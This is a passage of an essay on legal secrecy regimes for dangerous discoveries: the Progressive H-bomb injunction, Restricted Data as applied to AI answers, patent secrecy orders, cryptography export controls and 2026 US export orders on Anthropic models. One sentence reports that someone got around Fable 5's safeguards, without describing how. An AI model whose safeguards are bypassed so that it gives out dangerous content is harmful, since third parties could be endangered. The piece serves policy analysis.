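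Such an order is a prior restraint, meaning that it forbids publication in advance rather than punishing it afterwards, as a criminal penalty does. American courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech and a free press. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court left a narrow exception for matters such as wartime troop movements. In 1971 the Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

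James Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, pointed out that the government claimed it had to prove only that the article fit the definition of Restricted Data and that the publisher had the state of mind the Act requires. For disclosure, that means at least "reason to believe" that the data will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. On the government's theory, it did not need to show that anyone had classified the information in the article, or that the information had leaked from the government.

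The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. The government replied that some of it was not, and that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had published together. One of its witnesses, the physicist Hans Bethe, stated that the public literature did not reveal the design described in the article.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let someone build one in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many skilled people. He compared publication to revealing troop movements, and distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical and no specific statute had covered them.

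Warren was right that information can be public without being understood, as McMillan and Abelson's letter had been in the Soviet Union. But his main argument was the "disparity of risk", as he called it. If he wrongly stopped the magazine from publishing, a later court could correct the mistake, whereas wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war, which nobody could reverse.

This is a good reason to delay publication briefly while a court examines the evidence, but a weaker reason for a lasting ban, because it compares the worst outcome on one side with an ordinary loss on the other without considering how likely each is. The case for a lasting ban depends on how much it reduces the chance of disaster, which in turn depends on how much the article would help a weapons programme and how long the secret would otherwise last. Warren estimated neither, and he declined to appoint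 an expert panel to advise him because he thought it would only add more opinions. The magazine also refused a proposal for experts to mediate over deletions, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*.

The secret lasted about six months. In September the *Madison Press Connection* printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer and amateur researcher, that included a diagram and a list of the bomb's key components. The Justice Department said its publication had made the case moot and moved to drop it, along with a similar case against the *Daily Californian*. It said it might still bring criminal charges. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled on *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) with the single word "dismissed", and the magazine published Morland's article in November.

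Because of the dismissal, no appeals court ruled on whether the Constitution permits the government to restrict a private person's findings in this way. Richard Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc* that Warren's opinion continues to serve as precedent. Other courts can consider the opinion but do not have to follow it, and it concerned only a temporary order. The case also involved a weapon that government scientists had designed and classified decades earlier, so it did not test the doctrine on a discovery that was new even to the government.

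### Answers from an AI system

If an AI company's model gives a user a workable nuclear weapon design, the design is Restricted Data on the plain words of the Act, because "all data" has no exception for machine-generated data. Even if the answer contains only unclassified public facts, the department's rules allow officials to classify the combination if it reveals something secret. Most of what a model produces about physics would be outside the category, as would dangerous answers about biology or computer security, because the Act covers only nuclear matters.

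How the law would apply to the company is a matter of interpretation. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Kylie Zhang and Henderson argue that a company whose model gives out bomb-making instructions may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model worked them out from public sources. They distinguish between models that run on the company's servers and models whose weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, anyone can download. In the first case the company can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. In the second, if users could extract the design from the weights, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data, and the company could not recall them.

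The model cannot commit the offence because it is not a person. The company might, if it had reason to believe the answer would be used to harm the United States, and so might a user who sought the design with that intent. Zhang and Henderson think a court could readily find that the company had such reason, because Warren seemed to infer it from the danger of the article itself. They add that a company's public warnings about what advanced models could do might count against it. If courts took that view, a company that tested its models carefully and reported the dangers honestly would be in a worse legal position than one that did no testing.

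The First Amendment could still defeat the government's case. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that it probably protects text that people produce using a language model as a tool, and that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint". They also treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for such classification. Like Zhang and Henderson, they are predicting what courts would do. The text of the definition and the Secretary's power to classify private information are established law, but it is unsettled whether a model's answer is a communication by its owner and whether weights can be Restricted Data.

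The company would also have trouble finding out whether it had a secret. A language model can produce a convincing design that would not work, and the people best able to tell the difference are those who know the classified designs. The company could not look this up, because even the unclassified versions of the department's guides are available only to people who need them for their work. It could submit the design for review, but an employee would first have to notice it among all the model's other answers. If nobody did, the user might be the only person who knew the design existed.

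### A lawful power with a weak forum

The regime has a much better claim to legitimacy than Breit's committee had. Elected representatives created it by public statute, its rules state what may be secret and why, and the officials who decide are identifiable. Only two senior officials have the power over private discoveries, so it is also clear whom to hold responsible, which avoids Bovens's problem of many hands.

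The system is much weaker on accountability. The department writes the rules, applies them and hears the final administrative appeal. A court can become involved if the government seeks an injunction or prosecutes someone. But owners who benefit from secrecy have no reason to challenge it in court, and SILEX's owners did not. The one well-known court test ended before an appeals court could rule. In 2001 Secrecy News still described the constitutionality of such controls on private information as untested.

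A private discoverer who does not know that her result is dangerous has some protection from punishment, because the offence requires at least reason to believe that the result will cause harm. Once the department warns her, she loses that protection, and her work falls under a restriction that she had no part in making. The department must rule within 90 days when another agency sends it new information for classification, but its rules set no deadline for the Secretary's decision on a private discovery. A deadline and an appeal to a judge cleared to read the finding would remedy much of this without making any weapon design public.

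## Patent secrecy orders and the cost of withholding

The Atomic Energy Act covers a discovery about nuclear weapons as soon as someone makes it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to inventions in any field, but mainly to those that someone seeks to patent. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, and in exchange the government publishes how the invention works. Under a secrecy order, the government withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention.

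### How the government imposes an order

The Patent Office screens applications for inventions that might affect national security. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the rules depend on whether the government has a property interest in the invention. If it does, the head of the agency concerned can require secrecy if they believe publication "might" be detrimental to national security. If it doesn't, the Commissioner of Patents first decides whether publication might be detrimental and, if so, opens the application to the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and any other agency the President has designated. Everyone who reads the application signs a dated acknowledgement. An agency can then require a secrecy order only if it believes publication "would" be detrimental.

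The Commissioner must issue a secrecy order when an agency requests one, although the Patent Office can choose which private applications the agencies see. Most requests come from the military. According to its *Patent Security Reviews*, the Defense Technology Security Administration circulates applications to the armed services and defense agencies, collects their opinions and sends the Patent Office a joint recommendation.

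The USPTO manual *Secrecy Orders* (2022) describes three types of order. The mildest is for unclassified technology with military or space uses. It controls exports but lets the owner use the technical information widely. A stricter order requires owners who have a security agreement with the Defense Department to handle the invention like any other classified material. The general order bars disclosure to anyone without the Commissioner's written consent, although it often comes with a permit that relaxes this restriction.

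All three cover the invention itself, including details the inventor left out of the application. Unless the order permits it, the owner may not explain the invention even to an employee who did not already know of it. If the inventor has already described it to someone abroad, she must report this to the Patent Office and must not tell that person about the order. Keeping the order secret helps avoid the kind of clue Flerov found when American physicists stopped publishing.

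An inventor cannot avoid the review by applying abroad. For an invention made in the United States, the U.S. Code requires her to get a licence before filing abroad or wait six months after filing at home. If she does neither, she can lose her American patent. Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule, or knowingly discloses an invention under an order, faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The inventor may also forfeit the application and any claim against the government. But the penalty for disclosure applies only to people who know of the order, so someone who independently makes the same invention and does not know of the order can publish it without committing this offence.

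### Renewal and objection

A secrecy order lasts one year, and the agency can renew it any number of times by determining that the national interest still requires secrecy. Orders in force during a war continue until a year after hostilities end, and orders in force during a declared national emergency continue until six months after the emergency ends.

The owner can petition the Commissioner to lift the order, for example by showing that the invention is already in print. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) explains that the office forwards such petitions to the defense agency for a decision, so the agency that wanted the secrecy also decides whether to end it. After a refusal, the owner has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the Patent Office.

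The owner knows what the government is keeping secret, which an outsider challenging Restricted Data usually does not. But the owner has to contest the order without knowing the exact standard, because the government had not released its current criteria when the Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported on the programme. The Patent Office expects only about five petitions a year to lift an order, and about 20 to modify one or allow a particular disclosure.

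An owner can sometimes get an order lifted by deleting the sensitive part of the application. The remaining text must still explain the invention well enough for others to make it. If the company with the antiviral compound sought a patent, it might be able to describe how to make the drug without listing the mutations that let the virus escape.

### The orders in force

The Federation of American Scientists collects the Patent Office's figures in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which covers the years up to September 2024. For the following year, *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026), reports the total and the number of new orders on private inventors. The other two figures for that year come from an anonymous web page, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), which someone has evidently updated since 2024. These two figures account exactly for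 the rise in the total.

| Fiscal year | In force at end of year | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

Most orders cover inventions that the government helped fund (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). From 2020 to 2024, private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders, or about 11 percent. That share varies widely and was about half in 2018.

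The agencies rescinded 81 orders in those five years, while about 6,000 were in force at any time. These totals don't show whether the reasons for secrecy nearly always last or the agencies seldom review them closely. An inventor may also gain little when an order ends. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any of the inventions released in 2018 had since received a patent, the Patent Office had no record of one.

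Secrecy orders on private inventors are prior restraints, like the injunction against *The Progressive*. In a report on the figures for 2007, the Federation of American Scientists noted that nobody had successfully challenged the orders' constitutionality in court. In 2012 the Patent Office asked for comments on whether to withhold applications whose publication would harm the nation's economic security, according to the index in the Federation's *Invention Secrecy*. The statute mentions only national security, so withholding applications on economic grounds would have extended secrecy to protecting commercial advantage as well as preventing danger.

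### Who receives compensation

The government can use an invention while keeping it secret, but it has to pay. Once the Patent Office finds that it would grant the patent without the secrecy order, the owner can ask the agency that requested the order for compensation for the damage caused by secrecy and for any government use. If they cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the owner can sue for the rest. An owner who makes no such claim can still sue after the patent issues.

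Losses from a secrecy order are hard to prove because, as Hansen points out, an invention that never reached the market has no sales from which to estimate its value, and the order itself may have kept it off the market. Two inventors, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, sued the Air Force for compensation in May 2014 and settled in December 2015 for $63,000.

Having to pay compensation gives the agency some reason to think before it asks for an order. But only the inventor and those who take over the inventor's rights can claim it, and secrecy also harms other people. Competitors cannot improve on an invention they have never seen, customers cannot buy it, and if it is a medicine, patients may die without it. Compensation may even make these losses harder to notice, because the inventor is the outsider best placed to complain and has much less reason to do so after being paid fairly.

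### The cost of secrecy in the Second World War

The best measurement of these wider costs comes from the Second World War, when the Patent Office imposed secrecy on a much larger scale. Congress had first allowed secrecy orders near the end of the First World War and revived the power in 1940. By the end of the Second World War, the Patent Office had ordered secrecy for about 11,200 applications, and it then lifted most of the orders together.

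In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Daniel Gross (2019) used this episode to study the effects of secrecy. In the archives of the agencies that had advised the Patent Office, he found 8,475 of the secret applications, about three-quarters of the total. He also found about 20,000 applications that the agencies had considered for secrecy but not restricted. He used these as a comparison group because the agencies had thought them worth examining, but their inventors remained free to disclose them. If the war or a general change in technology explained a pattern among the secret applications, the same pattern should also have appeared in this group.

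To measure follow-on invention, Gross counted how often later patents cited the secret ones. Because most orders ended at about the same time, an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Patents kept secret longer received fewer citations. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which draws on an early draft of the study, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 percent more citations from later patents than those filed in 1940. Gross revised the paper before *Management Science* published it in 2023, so the figure is only a rough guide.

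Gross found no such difference in the comparison group. The loss also came mainly from other firms, as one would expect if secrecy caused it, since the inventor's own firm still knew about the invention. A measure based on the wording of later patents gave a similar result. Gross suggests that the policy may have eliminated a generation of follow-on invention. The evidence for a loss is good, but citations don't measure how valuable the missing inventions would have been.

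Secrecy also changed what firms chose to work on. Firms that had received many orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It came mainly from firms outside the government's wartime research effort, because these firms had no government customer for inventions they could not sell elsewhere. Large firms suffered less, and Gross notes that established firms may benefit when secrecy holds back new competitors, which gives them a reason to accept it.

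To measure commercial use, Gross looked at DuPont's catalogues of speciality chemicals. Until the late 1940s, chemicals that first appeared in a secret patent were less likely to be on sale. The delay outlasted the war, although one company's catalogues cover only a small part of the economy.

The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of print. Gross took new technical words from the titles of secret patents and tracked them in other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. After 1945, their use jumped and stayed higher relative to words from patents that had never been secret, which showed no such jump. This is good evidence about what the public could read, but the method cannot detect espionage. Because the agencies chose the most sensitive inventions for secrecy, other wartime controls may also have kept these words out of print.

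Gross did not try to estimate how much harm the secrecy prevented, so his results cannot show whether the programme's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They do show that secrecy has drawbacks even when it works as intended. Modern orders are far fewer than the wartime ones, but some last for decades.

"Penicillin" was one of the words that Gross traced to the secret patents. The Allied armies used penicillin widely during the war, so patent secrecy did not keep it from patients altogether. A body that withholds a treatment from every doctor does much more harm.

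### Why boards lean towards withholding

A board that fears blame tends to choose secrecy because the victims of a release are easier to see than the victims of withholding. In *Free to Choose* (1980), Milton and Rose Friedman made the same argument about drug regulators. An official who approves a harmful drug will see the victims in the newspapers, so even a well-meaning official will reject or delay too many good drugs.

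The history of thalidomide fits their argument. Thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, were born with severe defects after their mothers took this sedative. Frances Kelsey, the American reviewer who had refused to approve it, received a medal from President Kennedy. She deserved it, but a reviewer who gets a useful drug to patients a year sooner has no comparable event to point to. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the stricter American drug law of 1962 had harmed patients more through the loss of new medicines than it had helped them by keeping out bad ones. Critics have disputed how much of the fall in new drugs the law caused.

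Drug regulators face some pressure to approve drugs. A manufacturer knows that its drug is awaiting approval and loses money every month it waits. Patients can organise, as people with AIDS did in the 1980s when they demanded faster access to experimental drugs. If another country approves a drug first, everyone can compare the results. A board that withholds an AI system's answer faces none of this public pressure while the answer stays secret, because patients don't know what to demand. The company that owns the system might press for release, but it might also prefer to wait.

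Once another laboratory independently discovers and publishes a treatment the board has withheld, anyone can estimate how many people died while the board was holding it. They can blame the board only if they learn that it had the treatment earlier, so the board has a reason to keep its records closed even after the finding is public.

Irreversibility alone does not favour secrecy. Defenders of caution point out, as Judge Warren did in the *Progressive* case, that a board cannot take back what it has published, but deaths from delay are just as permanent. Waiting keeps the board's choice open, which helps only if the board is likely to learn something in the meantime. It might test whether the mutations really make the virus spread faster, or wait for a vaccine. The case for caution is strongest when publication could lead to a disaster from which civilisation would never recover, because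 the loss would be far greater than the immediate deaths.

### Comparing the two errors

A hypothetical example shows how to compare the two errors. Suppose a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, and another laboratory would discover and publish it in two years. Withholding it until then would result in 20,000 preventable deaths, but publishing it now might help someone cause a disaster that kills 10 million people.

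Let $r$ be the number of lives the treatment saves each year, $T$ the number of years until rediscovery and $H$ the number of deaths in the disaster. Let $\Delta p$ be the amount by which early publication raises the probability of the disaster. Withholding then saves more lives than it costs, on average, only if

$$\Delta p > \frac{rT}{H}$$

Here the right-hand side is 20,000 divided by 10 million, or 0.002 (0.2 percentage points). The other laboratory will publish in two years whatever the board does, so the board should count only the risk that early publication adds. Clinical trials would delay the benefit equally in both cases, so they would not change the comparison.

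| Time until rediscovery | Lives lost by withholding | Added risk above which withholding pays |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2,500 | 0.025 percentage points |
| 1 year | 10,000 | 0.1 percentage points |
| 2 years | 20,000 | 0.2 percentage points |
| 5 years | 50,000 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 10 years | 100,000 | 1 percentage point |

Withholding costs less when rediscovery is close, as the table shows, but the shorter period of secrecy also prevents less harm. If early publication adds roughly the same small risk every year, the cost and benefit of secrecy both grow in proportion to its length. The time to rediscovery then doesn't affect whether withholding is justified, and the benefit exceeds the cost if the added risk is more than 0.1 percentage points a year.

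Timing matters much more if a countermeasure is on the way. Suppose a vaccine that would remove the danger is one year off. If rediscovery is two years away, the board can withhold the treatment until the vaccine is ready and then publish. The one-year delay would lead to 10,000 deaths, but it would be expected to save more lives than it loses if publishing at once would have added more than 0.1 percentage points of risk. If rediscovery is only three months away, secrecy will end nine months before the vaccine arrives, and the board can prevent only the part of the risk that falls in those three months.

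The threshold also depends on whether the treatment works. If the chance is only one in ten, the expected deaths from two years' secrecy fall to 2,000, and withholding saves lives on balance when the added risk from release exceeds 0.02 percentage points. A board certain that the treatment works could reach the same threshold if it weighed blame instead of lives. If it expected blame for every death that followed a release but for only one in ten of the deaths caused by delay, it would withhold the treatment above 0.02 percentage points, even though withholding saves lives on balance only above 0.2.

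Gross's results suggest two reasons why the figure of 20,000 deaths may understate the harm from secrecy. It excludes people who might have been saved by other treatments that build on this one. And if secrecy slows research at other laboratories, it may postpone the rediscovery that would end the delay.

The added risk is the hardest number to estimate. Nobody has a record of similar releases from which to calculate a risk of 0.2 percentage points, or one chance in 500. Two careful experts could disagree by a factor of a hundred, which would be enough to reverse the decision. The time to rediscovery is easier to check, because others will eventually publish. If the board records its estimate with each decision, a reviewer can later compare the estimates with the actual dates and see whether the board tends to overestimate how long its secrets will last.

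## Cryptography, export controls and the exemption for fundamental research

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all serious work on cryptography, the science of codes. University researchers then began to publish on it, partly because banks and other businesses needed to protect data sent over telephone lines. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, feared that these papers would alert other countries to flaws in their own codes or help them attack American ones. The government could impose a secrecy order on an inventor who applied for a patent, but not on a researcher who simply published a paper. Export law was one possible way to restrict papers, and the government has since also used it on AI models.

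### The dispute over codes

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that speakers at its coming symposium on cryptography might break the law on arms exports. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982). The institute held the symposium anyway, and the government took no action. But professors presented some of their graduate students' papers. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce 1984) reports that Stanford's lawyers had told one student that the university might not pay to defend him, though it would defend a professor.

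Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. Meyer's letter still affected who spoke, but the students could not appeal because no official had made a decision.

In October 1977, a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device developed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the university. Six months later, the Patent Office formally ordered him to keep it secret, without giving a reason or telling him how long the order would last or whether he could appeal. The office lifted the order in June 1978, after protests and press coverage. Howard Bremer, the foundation's patent counsel, was evidently describing this case when he wrote that the foundation had not used the formal remedies (*Letter from Howard W. Bremer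 to Reagan Scurlock*, 1978). The agencies behind the order had apparently relented after the university's administrators intervened.

Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order on a cheap voice scrambler. A declassified NSA history, which Schneier (2021) discusses in *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, records that Inman chose to "err on the side of national security". Senator Warren Magnuson asked for a hearing on the inventors' behalf. Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that the NSA never held one but decided that the danger was "less severe than originally perceived", and that the order ended on 11 October 1978. In both cases the inventors had publicity and influential allies. An inventor without them would have had to rely on the formal appeal.

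The NSA also claimed in 1975 that it alone could fund cryptography research, but lawyers at the National Science Foundation (NSF) found no basis for this. The NSF later agreed to send the NSA proposals for comment but refused to accept an unexplained recommendation against funding. In 1980 Inman objected to proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption system, and suggested that they ask the NSA for support instead. The NSF funded both. Adleman had to report results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days during a review. Rivest's university, MIT, negotiated different wording. Pierce concludes that the NSA had gained control of NSF funding for cryptography, but these two grants suggest that it had influence but no veto.

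### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman thought the government had too little power over private work on codes, and he said so in a public speech that *Regulating Contested Reality* (Technology's Stories) calls unprecedented. At his request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members, including Davida, were the NSA's general counsel, university administrators, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies.

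The NSA wanted a law making it a crime to publish certain cryptographic work without its permission. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it did not feel able to judge how much secrecy was necessary. Its members had never sought the security clearances that would have let them examine the NSA's evidence. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

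The group proposed that authors send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would promptly suggest any changes, deletions or delays, giving reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or accept the result.

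Davida dissented from the proposal, arguing against any restraint. He thought basic research was too hard to separate from knowledge directly useful in real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme, a substantial number for a field that published fewer than 100 a year. It found security implications in two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those were settled. Pierce, quoting a 1982 book on the NSA, writes that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme. Both accounts could be true if a few institutions sent most of the papers. MIT, for example, already sent the NSA all its cryptography results.

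The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published before it could object. Pierce reports that the agency threatened to enforce stricter laws when researchers did not cooperate, which supports part of Davida's warning.

This scheme gave authors a better hearing than Breit's wartime committee or the patent system did. An author knew what was in the paper, could argue about it before people outside the NSA, and could publish anyway. But it suited a field that was unusual in having, as Wallerstein points out, only a few dozen researchers and one government agency that understood the subject thoroughly. An AI company whose system makes discoveries in many fields would have no single agency to consult.

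### How export law reaches knowledge

Meyer had relied on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. They require a licence to export weapons and other items on the United States Munitions List, or "technical data" about them. In 1983 technical data included any unclassified information that someone could use or adapt to make arms. A federal appeals court had noted in 1978 that this would cover the basic principles of the diesel engine, because military trucks have diesel engines.

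In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the President's science adviser that using export control rules to impose prior restraint on private cryptographers' ideas was unconstitutional. Their advice did not bind other officials. In 1982 government departments threatened to use the same rules to force the removal of more than 100 unclassified papers from an optical engineering symposium in San Diego. Today the rules' definition of technical data excludes information in the public domain and general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

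The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civilian and military uses and some less sensitive military items. The EAR define "technology" as the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Whether someone needs a licence depends on the technology, the country, the recipient and the purpose. Other countries control knowledge in similar ways. The Dutch government, for example, required an export licence for an influenza paper.

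If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Iranian engineer in its own office, American law treats this as an export to Iran, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or refugees, but it applies to most people on work and student visas, so a university laboratory could commit an export offence by discussing controlled technology in an ordinary group meeting.

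### The exclusion and how to lose it

Disputes like the one in San Diego led the National Academy of Sciences to convene a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The panel reported in 1982 that a policy of "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually weaken American technology, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The panel accepted limited restrictions in a few sensitive areas of university research. In those areas, it proposed letting the government review papers for 60 days and ask for changes, with the university keeping the right to publish.

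In September 1985, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, which set a simpler rule. Federally funded fundamental research would remain unrestricted as far as possible, and an agency that needed to control it would have to classify it. The directive defined fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, unlike proprietary research and industrial development. It still allowed restrictions imposed by statute, so export law could still apply.

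The export regulations now contain their own version, the fundamental research exclusion. Under the EAR, technology that results from fundamental research is exempt if the researchers intend to publish it, are free to do so, and have not accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". The exemption still applies after a brief delay to protect a patent, or a sponsor's check that a paper does not reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. It does not apply if a contract lets the sponsor forbid publication, though the results can qualify again if the sponsor later removes the restriction. The exclusion covers only what the research produces, so controlled information that a company gives the researchers at the start remains controlled.

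John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for sharing data from research that did not qualify for the exemption. He was developing plasma devices to help steer military drones, under an Air Force contract held by a local company. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data and took project documents on a trip to China. The university's export officer had warned him that the project was subject to export controls. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data were on the Munitions List.

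### Code as speech

Two researchers challenged the licensing of encryption programs as a violation of the First Amendment. In 1992 the State Department told one of them, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, appeals had no firm deadline, and courts could not review a refusal. By the time of the ruling, the Commerce Department had taken over the licensing of commercial encryption.

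The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and in January 2000 the government relaxed its encryption rules, so Bernstein's victory never became binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter containing the code but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that the government may have more room to regulate code than ordinary text, because code also makes computers perform tasks, and sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new export rules. A written explanation of an AI system's finding resembles Junger's printed chapter. Model weights are a harder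 case, because people run them but rarely read them.

### When an AI system makes the discovery

Suppose a company's unreleased model finds a new attack on a widely used encryption method, as AI systems did in 2026. The company has not decided whether to publish the attack. A purely mathematical result might need no licence, but the EAR control some technology for code-breaking tools, so the attack might be controlled unless it counts as fundamental research.

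Under the ITAR, a company's work on the attack would not count as fundamental research, because the exclusion applies only to accredited American universities. Under the EAR a company can qualify, and the definition does not depend on whether a person or a machine did the reasoning. The test is whether the company's researchers intend to publish the attack and are free to do so. While the company is still deciding whether to allow publication, the natural reading is that they are not free to publish.

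| What the company does with the attack | Likely position under the EAR |
|---|---|
| Commits to publishing it | Exempt |
| Delays briefly to apply for a patent | Exempt |
| Gives a safety board a veto over publication | Not exempt unless the board approves |
| Keeps it as a trade secret | Not exempt |
| Publishes it | Exempt, with narrow exceptions for some software |

The rules allow a short review to protect patents or a sponsor's secrets, but make no such allowance for a company checking whether a result is dangerous. If a company's safety board can veto publication, the company may need a licence before a foreign member of the board can read the result. The board might therefore have to pass over the best cryptographer available because of their nationality. Advice like the NSA's under the 1981 scheme would not cause this problem, because authors were free to ignore it.

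Export law also treats publication more leniently than selective sharing. The company may need a licence to show the attack to one trusted laboratory abroad but generally needs none to publish it for everyone. This makes sense as a protection for free speech, because requiring a licence to publish would be a prior restraint. But it works badly as a way of reducing danger, because it discourages the company from privately warning a foreign software maker before publishing.

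### Controls on the models themselves

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, tried to control the weights of advanced AI models by creating a new category for models trained with at least $10^{26}$ computing operations. Exporting their weights would require a licence for every destination, and the bureau would normally refuse one unless the destination was on a list of favoured countries. Publication removed the control, as it does for fundamental research. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* notes that the rule exempted weights that a company had published, as well as closed models less powerful than the strongest published one.

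The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a new rule formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 and removed the control on weights. The new controls concern advanced chips and the data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies and others.

Meanwhile, the department had briefly asserted a much wider power. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it shut the models off for everyone.

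According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it argued that the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, but its account of the letter matches that of Bloomberg News, which saw a copy and reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026).

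The legal grounds were doubtful. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but his order covered foreign nationals from every country, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out. He also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the Commerce Department authority over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

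On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. For 18 days the order had cut people off from every answer the models might have given them, including harmless ones, whereas a secrecy order or a Restricted Data classification withholds a particular finding.

### Who answers for an export decision

When the Commerce Department refuses an ordinary export licence, it gives the applicant its reasons and allows an appeal within the department. The law keeps licence applications confidential, and the public does not find out which officer decided. Congress has exempted the department's export decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. A company can still argue in court that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's legal powers, but it is hard to get a judge to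 consider whether the officer misjudged the risk.

Lutnick at least signed the June order, so everyone knew whom to question. Within a week, House members asked whether the department had followed the public notice process required for controls on emerging technology, in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada also sued. Lutnick then withdrew the controls, so a court may not need to decide whether they were lawful. The publication of Hansen's letter ended the *Progressive* case in a similar way.

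Responsibility for the November rule is less clear. The Commerce Department issued it, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the department said the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. The department set a deadline for public comments that fell two months after the rule took effect.

Under the fundamental research exclusion, researchers who commit to publishing can work with foreign colleagues without asking anyone's permission. This is its great advantage, and it gives universities a strong reason to refuse secret contracts. But the exclusion also rewards a laboratory for promising to publish before anyone knows what it will find. A laboratory that reserves the right to hold back a dangerous result may have to screen its staff by nationality and apply for licences. The government could reduce this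 burden by allowing a short, independent safety review on the same terms as a patent delay. The exclusion would continue to apply unless the reviewers gave written reasons for a longer hold.

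## An expert board and the H5N1 influenza papers

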